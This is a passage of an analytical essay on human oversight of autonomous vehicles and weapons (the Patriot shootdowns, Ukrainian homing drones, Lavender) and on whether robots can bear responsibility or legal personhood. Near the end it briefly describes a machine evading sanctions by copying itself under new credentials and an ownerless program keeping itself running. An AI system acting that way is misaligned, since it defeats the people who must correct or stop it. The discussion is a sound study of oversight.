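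In Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the estimates crossed the threshold for overload "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time". The commanders still completed their missions, often in difficult heat or wind. If "frequently" meant ten overloads of three minutes each, they would take up a quarter of a two-hour mission. A lot can also go wrong in a few minutes of combat, where, unlike at a training site, an enemy may be trying to cause the overload.

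*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another paper from the programme, describes a team in which one person could direct the swarm because others were looking after it. The operator turned the mission plan into swarm tactics, while a commander followed the situation and a health engineer monitored the network and the condition of individual robots. A field operations officer and support staff dealt with the machines on the ground.

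The trials are good evidence that a trained person can direct 100 robots through a mission, but much weaker evidence that she can catch a mistake by one of them. If she divided her attention equally among the robots and did nothing else, each would get 36 seconds an hour.

### What the supervisor still decides

| Robots per person | Example | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilot steering an FPV drone | Single actions |
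| 4 | Cummings and Mitchell's simulated drones | Changes to each drone's plan, and whether to fire or veto |
| About 20 to 40 | Waymo's remote agents | Exceptions that the software refers to them |
| More than 100 | OFFSET commander | Goals and boundaries for the group, with minor adjustments |

A person's role depends on more than the number of robots. Someone supervising 100 slow robots could approve every important action if such actions were rare and could wait, but not if all the robots needed approval in the same minute.

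At Waymo's ratio, engineers rather than the agents also largely decide which situations the agents look at, because they set beforehand how uncertain the software must be before it sends a request. If the software wrongly assigns high confidence to a closed lane being open, the car may not send a request.

A person supervising a swarm may be able to stop the whole group but have no practical way to judge one machine's choice. If one robot in 100 makes a mistake, a stop button that also halts the other 99 doesn't help much. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on human teams working with drone swarms, warns that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt the system or disagree with it.

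## How people and machines divide the decision to attack

In an attack, a person or machine has to find and identify a target, choose a weapon, approve the attack, carry it out and check the result. An operator who has no say in one of these steps may still control another. Weapons that people lump together as "killer robots" divide these steps between people and machines in quite different ways.

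### Four weapons compared

With a remotely piloted drone, people do nearly everything. The pilot sees a truck through the drone's camera, he and his commander decide that it is an enemy truck and worth a drone, and he steers the drone until it hits. If a family car pulls up beside the truck in the last few seconds, he can still turn the drone away.

A homing drone works the same way until its operator locks the target. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which retells a Business Insider report, the operator chooses the target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software, which can then follow it on their own. Marking the target approves the attack, and the operator can call the drone off afterwards only if the radio link survives.

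A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Israeli Harpy, for example, listens for the signals of air-defence radars and dives on the source. The people who launch it choose the area, the time and the type of target, so they approve attacks on a class of objects without knowing which one it will hit. (Some other loitering munitions send video to an operator who picks the target, which makes them more like the first two weapons.)

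In automatic mode, a ship's missile defence system tracks an approaching object by radar, and a computer classifies it by its speed, height and course, picks a gun or an interceptor missile, and fires. The captain gives approval by switching the mode on. The crew can stop the system if they notice a mistake in time.

| Step | Piloted drone | Homing drone | Searching munition | Ship's defence, automatic mode |
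|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Pilot | Operator | People pick the area, munition finds the object | Radar and computer |
| Choose a weapon | Pilot or commander | Operator or commander | Commander, before launch | Computer |
| Approve | Pilot or commander | Operator, by locking the target | Commander, before launch | Captain, by switching the mode on |
| Strike | Pilot | Software | Munition | Computer |
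| Assess | People, often with a second drone | People, often with a second drone | People, if anything is watching | Radar and crew |
| Time from the last necessary human decision to impact | Under a second | Seconds | Up to hours | Possibly hours |

The last row matters because the facts can change after the person decides. A ship's defence system looks like the most autonomous weapon in the table, but it mostly shoots at missiles, which have nobody aboard. The moral risk is that it will mistake an aircraft for a missile.

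### Short warning

Suppose an anti-ship missile flies just above the waves at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. The curve of the Earth hides it until the ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. It will hit the ship about 29 seconds later (20,000 ÷ 680).

The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the computer needs 5 seconds to track and classify the missile, and the ship has to destroy it at least 2 kilometres away to avoid the debris. The missile reaches that distance 26.5 seconds after detection. An interceptor that averages 800 metres per second needs 2.5 seconds to get there, so it must launch no later than 24 seconds after detection. Subtracting the computer's 5 seconds leaves a person 19 seconds to decide.

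This allows for one shot. If the captain wants time for a second shot, the first interception has to happen further out, say at 8 kilometres. The missile gets there after 17.6 seconds and the interceptor needs 10 seconds, which leaves 2.6 seconds for the decision. If four missiles came at once, the captain would have less than a second to decide on each.

Armies and navies accepted automatic defences long before the current argument about drones. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal (2019), in *Towards Responsible Autonomy*, a study for the Dutch defence ministry, note that more than thirty countries have operated supervised or fully autonomous systems for decades, most often where engagements happen too fast for people to respond, and that these systems raised little ethical concern. The need for speed is a much weaker reason to automate an attack on a parked truck, because the attacker usually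 chooses when to begin.

### Lost communications

A drone is most likely to lose contact with its pilot just before it hits its target. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, and defenders put jammers near the things they want to protect. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 200 metres from an equally powerful jammer, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10,000 ÷ 200)² = 2,500 times as strong as the pilot's. The drone is also descending, so hills and buildings may block the pilot's signal.

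Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the Hornet strike drone can lose its Starlink satellite connection in a steep dive.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes how homing software let a drone finish an attack after losing contact with its pilot. Two Ukrainian pilots had failed to hit warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding, because jamming brought their drones down. A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a drone called Bumblebee. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map, and Lipa locked onto it and flipped a switch. The drone lost contact with both men as it neared the ground, but kept the building in view and exploded against an outer wall. It is unclear whether anyone was hurt.

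Even when a target is fixed, like a warehouse, people can move towards it after lock-on. The Lupynis drone can fly its last 18 seconds without a pilot, long enough for someone walking at 1.5 metres per second to cover 27 metres. A person who was well clear of the target at lock-on can therefore be beside it at impact. The operator may see this through another drone's camera and be unable to prevent it.

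### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented failure of a shared decision to fire involves Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can also abort the missile in flight. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting off nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly would be flying. The Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode. But Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too fast for the semi-automatic mode, and the Army came out of that war trusting automation.

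On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

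The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found faults in almost every part of the arrangement. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without a warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted identification code might have helped, but the missile battery had not loaded it.

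The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.

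The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working without proper links to its headquarters. The same summary states that the crew launched the missile, so "autonomous" here does not mean that the machine fired by itself. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that advises against "autonomous fire units", probably in the same sense, and separately recommends operating Patriot manually.

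After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before anything fired. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which stopped it from shooting. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, where a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the false target, searched with its own seeker and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

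A person had therefore taken the decisive step without meaning to approve an attack. The standby procedure let the officer veto an attack, but it also gave one command two meanings.

The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery. Nobody was injured.

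#### What the inquiries concluded

US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and disciplined nobody, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004). After the F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the board's own view that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. The father of White, the F/A-18 pilot, is an Air Force veteran and did not hold the operators responsible either, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

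The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, attributed Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft in Iraq to poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defence systems, and an operating method that was "largely automatic". That method suits a heavy missile attack, but Patriot crews in Iraq faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare classification errors can account for a large share of the targets fired on. US Patriot units fired on 11 targets, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, though the error rate per encounter was higher because many flights never came near a battery.

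Crews also had a reason to fire when in doubt. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare thousands of possible deaths from a missed missile with fewer than ten from shooting down an aircraft. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill 2, firing minimises expected deaths whenever 1,000*p* > 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the missile is real. That is true for any chance above 0.2%. But an anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the battery itself. With 10 lives at risk there, the threshold would be 17%, so a single rule to engage early doesn't fit both cases.

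The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that people need better training, but doubts that even a well-trained crew can reliably supervise a system like Patriot, because crew members must stay alert for hours and then understand an unfamiliar situation within a minute. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took authority away from crews by requiring its own approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says getting that approval often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile.

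Misidentification is still a problem at sea. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, and that both crew members ejected safely. The incident alone doesn't show whether the ship's computer or its crew made the mistake.

### Who chose the target in Ukraine

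Most of the drones with homing software in Ukraine seem to attack targets that people have selected. Zhluktenko says that every system now deployed keeps a human in the loop to a large extent. He serves in a Ukrainian regiment, so he has good access but also a reason to reassure foreign readers. An expert told UNN, however, that Ukrainian drones use AI to select and recognise targets in practically every published long-range strike on Russian supplies.

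Part of the disagreement may come from the word "identify". Ukraine's defence ministry says the LITAVR drone's guidance system "identifies the target" and steers the drone to it, according to UNIAN. This could mean that the software decides what to attack, or only that it recognises the object its operator marked. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* fits the second reading, since it says the system identifies the *selected* target.

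Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, falls somewhere between human control and full autonomy. Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft with drones smuggled close to the bases in trucks. When some drones lost their signal, they reportedly continued along planned routes, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected a target. People had chosen the bases, the routes and the kind of target. If this account is accurate, software triggered at least some of the attacks without a person confirming the particular aircraft.

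Bumblebee is also hard to classify. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that it can pick out a target from a stored database, lock onto it and hit it, with or without a pilot. The manufacturer's documents list more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but that total doesn't show how often anyone used the more autonomous functions. In the Borysivka strike, two people picked the building.

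The strongest evidence of a drone choosing its own target comes from the Zaporizhzhia strike in July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first of their kind that Ukraine has documented. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains why investigators think AI controlled the drone. Drones of this kind had no antennas for remote control, but a drone flying a fixed route to fixed coordinates would also lack them. Stronger evidence came from an unencrypted computer module, which contained pictures of the terrain and code that, according to Ukrainian experts, showed the system had been trained to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

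Some of that evidence comes from two drones that failed to explode in earlier attacks, which makes it better evidence of what such drones can do than of what this one did. The drone in July hit the wall of a building next to the petrol station, so its target is also an inference. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says it would be the first documented case if the findings hold up.

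Operators still sent the drone to that petrol station, so the title of International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* overstates the machine's role. The article also describes another Russian drone, the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says can select targets by itself. The article's evidence is second-hand and comes from one side in the war.

### Uncertain cases elsewhere

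There is less evidence from other wars. In May 2025 Pakistan said it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions that India had launched. Harop can home in on radar signals, but it can also send video to an operator who confirms or aborts the attack, so its use in a war doesn't show that it chose its own targets.

A better-known case from Libya is equally uncertain. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied to the Libyan government had used weapons including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 was in an autonomous mode during an attack, or that one killed anybody, though news stories described this as the first time an autonomous robot had killed people. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the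 drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. He had an interest in saying so, but the report doesn't contain the evidence to refute him.

### Approval in name only

A person who approves every attack may still decide very little. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their report was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said that at one stage he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to the report, the main check was often whether the person was a man, although the military knew that about 10% of the software's identifications were wrong.

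Lavender is relevant here because it found and identified targets, which a person then formally approved. It is not a robot, and human pilots carried out the air strikes on the people it marked. If it produces 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each can finish in about five and a half hours. If he checks only the person's sex, he may catch a few women on the list, but he will approve every man marked by mistake. A longer check wouldn't help either if he had no independent information.

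The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own orders.

The two accounts contradict each other on what the software did, but less clearly on the reviews, because a rule may require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The investigation relies on anonymous witnesses, and the military's statement describes what analysts are supposed to do. Records of how long each review took, what the reviewer looked at and how often reviewers rejected a name would be much better evidence than either account.

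Hawley saw a milder form of this with Patriot. American rules required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had defined the term clearly, and in practice it could mean little more than having somebody at the controls.

### Arkin's case for lawful robots

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. He developed this argument from 2007 onwards, starting with how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fear, anger and a wish for revenge can lead to crimes. A robot has none of these emotions, and because it needn't protect itself, it can wait to find out whether a person is armed. Arkin claims only that robots might do less harm than the soldiers they replaced, not that they would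 be perfect.

Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", separate software that blocks an attack unless it satisfies rules derived from the laws of war. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal similarly recommend that the Dutch army build core rules of engagement into the design of its robots.

The governor resembles the speed limiter on a factory arm, but the limiter only has to measure a distance. A governor must determine whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or somebody trying to surrender, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. The second judgment depends on the commander's plans as much as on what a camera can record. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that current drone software compares images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator would. Such software might identify a propane tank correctly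 but be unable to determine whether attacking it is lawful.

Arkin could reply that commanders should use such robots only where these judgements are easy, for example against submarines or tanks far from any town. That seems right, but it gives up much of the original promise, because the robots would then be absent from the populated areas where soldiers commit most of their crimes against civilians.

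A second objection is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. Soldiers are too, but their mistakes vary, while a thousand drones with the same software may all make the same mistake at once. An enemy who discovers the mistake can trigger it. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to protect civilians, Anews reports.

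The Patriot shootdowns also show that a machine's lack of emotion doesn't prevent errors. The crews may well have been afraid, but the errors that started both shootdowns came from the classification system. A robot won't commit a massacre out of anger, but it also won't refuse an order to commit one unless somebody has built in a rule that its commanders can't remove.

### The dignity objection

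Some critics would object to Arkin's robots even if the robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers would. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power to decide who lives and dies, because it can't appreciate what it means to take a life. The machine kills a person because measurements of him match a profile, and nobody has considered whether he in particular should die or be spared.

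One reply to the objection that autonomous weapons violate human dignity is that war has never treated people with much consideration. An artillery crew may kill somebody 20 kilometres away whom they never see, and it's hard to believe that being killed by a shell is more dignified than being killed by a drone. Another reply is that if autonomous weapons saved lives, insisting on human decisions would mean accepting more deaths for the sake of a more dignified way of dying. A civilian who could choose beforehand would probably prefer the smaller chance of being killed.

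The first reply is weaker than it looks, because somebody did decide to shell that place at that time and could explain why. With a munition that searches for hours, nobody decides even the exact place and time. The second reply is stronger. Dignity may be a reason to prefer human decisions when the expected deaths are about equal, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh a large difference in deaths.

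The objection is strongest against weapons that target people and has almost no force against a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. It also applies to some attacks that a human approves. If somebody must seriously consider the victim, a 20-second check of his sex is hardly enough.

### What evidence could settle

Arkin's claim about error rates is partly testable. Researchers could show the same recorded scenes to the software and to trained soldiers, and count how often each would attack a civilian. To be 95% confident that the software's error rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 representative scenes without an error. But soldiers watching recordings aren't frightened or angry, and Arkin's argument depends on the mistakes that fear and anger cause. Investigations of real strikes would include those mistakes, if armies kept consistent records and released the results.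 Both kinds of evidence would soon become unreliable once an enemy began to disguise its vehicles.

Evidence could settle many disputes about the human role in an attack. A drone's stored data might show whether an operator marked the object it hit, and a reviewer's records could show whether he ever rejected the machine's choices. Planting errors among those choices would show how many he catches.

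Tests cannot show how much it matters that a person, not a machine, makes the decision to kill. They also cannot settle by themselves how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify, since soldiers and lawyers with the same facts may disagree. Even if a robot's decisions matched those of the majority, somebody would have chosen to build that judgement into it.

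## Why responsibility is not assigned to the robot

A parent would blame a chauffeur who drove past a stopped school bus, even if a bad instructor had taught him to drive. When a Waymo robotaxi illegally passed a stopped school bus, a remote agent had given it incorrect information, but the car's software determined that it would go, much as a chauffeur might. It isn't obvious why people should blame the agent, the engineers or the company instead of the car.

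### What a responsible agent needs

Philosophers disagree about responsibility, but most of their accounts draw on the same few conditions. A responsible agent controls what it does and knows what it is doing. It understands moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt somebody, and can answer for its choices when others challenge them. It usually has something to lose from being punished.

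These conditions come from thinking about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), accounts of responsibility usually describe human agents whose actions have clear, direct consequences. But being human isn't enough to meet the conditions, and many people are excused for failing one. A sleepwalker lacks control, a nurse who injects a mislabelled drug lacks knowledge, and a two-year-old doesn't yet grasp why hitting is wrong.

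Having something to lose is the most doubtful condition of responsibility, because a dying murderer may have nothing left to lose and still deserve blame. It matters more for accountability and liability, which depend on consequences that other people can impose.

### Testing a robotaxi

The car that passed the school bus meets the requirement of control fairly well. Its software compared possible actions and picked one, and it would have picked another if its model of the scene had been different. The fact that it only followed its program is a weak reason to say it had no real choice, since cause and effect may govern a human brain just as strictly, and many philosophers think people can be responsible anyway. A better reason for doubt is that the car has no control over its aims and can't, for example, choose to reduce the weight it gives to punctuality.

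The car also has some knowledge. Its model of the scene may include the bus, the stop sign and a child on the pavement, with an estimate of where each will be in two seconds. In this case the car had incorrect information, which would partly excuse a human driver too. The model doesn't need to include anything about what being hit would mean for the child.

The gap is wider for moral reasons. Suppose the planner gives each option one penalty point for every second of delay and a million for hitting a child. If waiting for the bus takes 20 seconds, the car will wait whenever the chance of hitting a child is above 20 in a million. If an engineer cuts the million points to a thousand, the car will pass the bus at any risk up to 2%. It will drive just as smoothly, and nothing in it will detect that the penalty is too low. Real planners are more complicated, and a learned one may contain no such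 number, but people still choose the examples and the scoring that shape it.

A robot with a language model is harder to judge, because it could write a good paragraph on why drivers should stop for school buses. If the language model doesn't steer the robot, the paragraph is little evidence of why the robot acted as it did. If it does steer, the test is whether moral considerations change what the robot does in situations unlike those it trained on. Even a robot that passed might only be imitating people who understand such considerations, and it is unclear what further evidence would show whether it was.

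The car's logs can help an investigator work out why it went past the bus. But answering for a choice also means defending it or admitting that it was wrong, and then acting differently. At Waymo, engineers do this by reading the logs, deciding whether the choice was defensible and changing the software if it wasn't. The car could play a recorded apology, but without the engineers' work, Waymo's cars would keep passing buses in the same way.

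### Causing harm and being responsible for it

The car helped to cause the violation, but an icy road or a worn brake pad can also help to cause one, and nobody holds those responsible. People want to treat robots differently because robots can be unpredictable and because they pursue goals.

A learned controller may do something that the engineers who trained it did not foresee. That may excuse the engineers, but it doesn't show that the machine understood anything, since geologists can fail to foresee a landslide too. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of the harm that autonomous weapons cause. If he is right, that is a reason to worry about using such weapons, but it doesn't make the weapons themselves blameworthy.

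Pursuing a goal isn't enough to make something morally responsible. A dog that chases a ball into traffic has a goal, picks its own route and is hard to predict. If it causes a crash, its owner may have to pay, but few people would think the dog had done something morally wrong. The same is true of a toddler who runs after the ball.

*Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) adds the political argument that, in a society where everyone may pursue their own plans, people have the right to act freely only if they can recognise the same right in others and be blamed when they violate it. Small children therefore don't have this right in full. A machine can't meet the condition, so it has no right of its own to act freely. Anyone who uses a machine to pursue their goals lends it their own right to act and keeps the duties that come with that right.

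The argument works best when the user is easy to identify. A robotaxi's passenger uses the car in the ordinary sense, but he only picks the destination, so blaming him for how it drives would be odd. The company that sends the car out to earn money seems a better candidate for blame. California's freeway ban fits this reading because it applied to all of Waymo's driverless cars, not only those that had entered construction zones.

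### Punishing a machine

People have tried punishing objects before. Until 1846, a coroner's jury in England could declare a cart that had killed someone forfeit to the Crown. In practice, the punishment usually fell on the owner, who paid the cart's value instead of giving it up.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes four purposes of sanctions: to deter others, to satisfy a need for justice, to remove a faulty agent and to reform it. Removal and reform work on robots, but they look much like ordinary maintenance. Scrapping the car that passed the school bus would leave thousands of others with much the same software. Changing the software would do more good, but it would resemble fixing a faulty brake, which nobody considers punishment.

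In training, engineers often give a robot a negative score for a bad outcome, and some of them call this a punishment. The score changes the robot's parameters and therefore its behaviour. When a fine changes a driver's behaviour, it is because he knows why he received it and wants to avoid another. The robot doesn't need to know or want anything for the score to work. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke quote the philosopher Daniel Tigard, who accepts that machines can't suffer as people do but thinks they should still bear the consequences of harmful behaviour and learn from them. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it seems to describe correction more than punishment.

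A robot can be deterred only if it has something to lose. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that the threat of losing property could deter AI systems that own it, as it can deter people and companies. A company could build a robot that plans its actions to protect its bank balance, and a fine would then change what the robot does. But an engineer would still have to choose the penalty by deciding how much the balance matters compared with an injury to a pedestrian.

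Leibo and colleagues point out that a machine might evade a sanction by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as some people close an indebted company and open another. A robot can't copy its own body, but its owner can load the same software into another robot.

That leaves the need for justice. Some victims might feel better after seeing the car crushed. But crushing it could also satisfy the public and take the pressure off the people who could prevent the next accident.

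### Electronic personhood

The law can treat something as a person even if it has no mind. A company, for example, can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. A robot that can't deserve blame might therefore still be a suitable defendant in a claim for compensation.

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution, asked the European Commission to consider six options for dealing with harm caused by robots. The last was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The others included compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The Parliament was worried that robots that learn from their own experience would cause harm that nobody could trace to a particular person, so victims wouldn't know whom to sue.

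In a proposal about liability, the European Parliament described the autonomy of robots as purely technological and held that a human must be responsible, at least for now. It suggested that the longer a person trains a robot, the more responsibility that person should bear for what it does.

A company can be a defendant because people run it and own it. Its directors read the letter from the court and decide whether to settle, and its shareholders lose money if it has to pay. A court can sometimes also punish directors who run the company recklessly. A robot has no one in these roles, so the comparison between robots and companies is weaker than it looks. If the robot's owner responds to the lawsuit and pays on its behalf, it would be simpler to sue the owner.

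Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in 2017 that electronic personhood would invite abuse. They accepted that lawmakers could declare a robot a person, and that very careful planning might make it answerable. Without such planning, they argued, makers and owners could use the robot to avoid liability, and a victim who won in court might find that the robot had no money. Their example was the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the tin market. It went bankrupt when the price of tin collapsed, and the English courts would not let its creditors collect from those states.

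Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each an electronic person with €50,000 in its account. About once a year, one of them causes an injury that costs the victim €800,000. The victim receives €50,000 and is €750,000 short. The company also has less reason to prevent the injury. A safety improvement that would prevent it for €200,000 a year is worth buying if the company must pay the full €800,000, but not if it can lose only €50,000.

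Compulsory insurance could cover the missing €750,000. But the victim's protection would then come from the insurance, which the law can require the owner to buy without making the robot a legal person.

Company law already allows something similar. In a 1966 case, a man had divided his taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and one of the cabs had badly injured a pedestrian. New York's highest court held that the pedestrian had not made a case for reaching the owner's personal assets. A robotaxi company could try the same arrangement today, so the objection isn't peculiar to robots, but that is a poor reason to give owners another way to shield their assets.

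The proposal was never adopted. In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields signed an open letter against it. An expert group set up by the Commission concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing people and companies could bear liability for the harm. The Parliament itself agreed in a 2020 resolution on liability for artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who supply and use AI systems, and does not create electronic persons. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws ruling out legal personhood for artificial intelligence.

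### Moral agents without minds

Some philosophers think the conditions at the start of this section set the bar in the wrong place. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate being a moral agent from being responsible. On their account, a machine can be a moral agent without free will or mental states if it has three abilities:

- It responds to its surroundings by changing its state.
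- It can change its state without an outside stimulus.
- It can change the rules by which it changes state.

Whether the agent has these abilities depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The observer then sets a threshold for acceptable behaviour. The agent is good if all its actions meet the threshold, and evil if any action does not.

Floridi and Sanders's approach makes it possible to judge what a machine does without first settling whether it has a mind, and they also apply it to animals and organisations. It also has some odd results. If the threshold for a robotaxi is to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room, a car that passes 10,000 cyclists correctly and leaves the next one 1.4 metres counts as evil, though most people use that word for something worse.

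*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, uses their own levels of abstraction to argue against them, by comparing the user's view of a machine with the designer's. A car may seem to its passenger to adapt to the traffic, while a designer who can see that a fixed table controls its responses knows that its rules never change. According to the reply, such a machine is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. This argument seems to apply to a network that engineers freeze after training, because its parameters are in effect a very large fixed table. It would be harder to apply to a robot that kept learning in use.

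Even if Floridi and Sanders are right, little would change in practice. In their account, a machine can be a source of evil, which is a reason to correct it or switch it off, but they don't claim that it is responsible.

### Groups of people and machines

Harm often results from many small contributions, none of which seems very bad on its own. In the Patriot attack on the British Tornado, for example, the computer's broad criteria, the missing identification code and the crew's training all helped cause it. It seems artificial to put all the blame on one person.

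In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi discusses networks of agents that are human, artificial or a mixture of the two. He proposes that every agent that contributed to a harm should bear full responsibility for it, whether or not it intended the harm, unless it can show that it should be excluded. The aim is to give each agent a reason to improve the whole network. The proposal borrows from strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay for certain kinds of harm even if they did nothing wrong.

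Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that spreading responsibility over groups can be unfair to people who were neither malicious nor careless, and that it may be spread so widely that nobody is held accountable. The first objection is serious if responsibility means blame, but less so if it only means a duty to help put things right. The Tornado case suggests that assigning a share of responsibility to the machine would mean little. Somebody had to narrow the criteria, load the code and change the training, and the computer could do none of these by itself.

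### Personhood in pieces

The most ambitious recent case for giving machines legal duties comes from Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, a sister company of Waymo. They think personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that societies put together to solve practical problems, so it is a mistake to ask whether a machine really is a person. A machine could have some of these rights and duties without the rest. For example, it might be able to sign contracts and pay damages but not vote.

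People who propose making robots legal persons give two precedents, neither of which required anyone to believe that the thing involved had a mind. In maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for harm it has caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hiding behind other companies. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognise its place in the lives of the local Māori people.

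They worry most about a machine without an owner, such as a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They argue that requiring every machine to have a registered owner or guardian wouldn't be enough, because the owner may disappear. They suggest registering such machines, with money set aside for damages, and allowing a court to take away the registration.

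This proposal is better than the 2017 one because it specifies what the machine would owe and how a court could enforce it, but it is less useful for robots than for software. A robot needs charging and repairs, so it is unlikely to keep running for many years after its owner loses interest in it. Seizing a ship also works partly because the ship may be worth millions and its owner will come to court to get it back, which the owner of a used delivery robot would not do.

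Leibo and colleagues also mention a Roman arrangement in which a slave traded with a separate fund and the owner was liable only up to the value of that fund. A modern version for robots would have the same problem as the €50,000 account, unless the fund could cover the worst injury or the owner remained liable for the rest.

| View | What the machine would bear | What would remain with people |
|---|---|---|
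| Floridi and Sanders | Moral judgement of its actions as good or evil | Responsibility for designing, correcting and stopping it |
| Floridi on networks | A default share of responsibility, which in practice means correction | Responsibility for their own contributions, even without fault |
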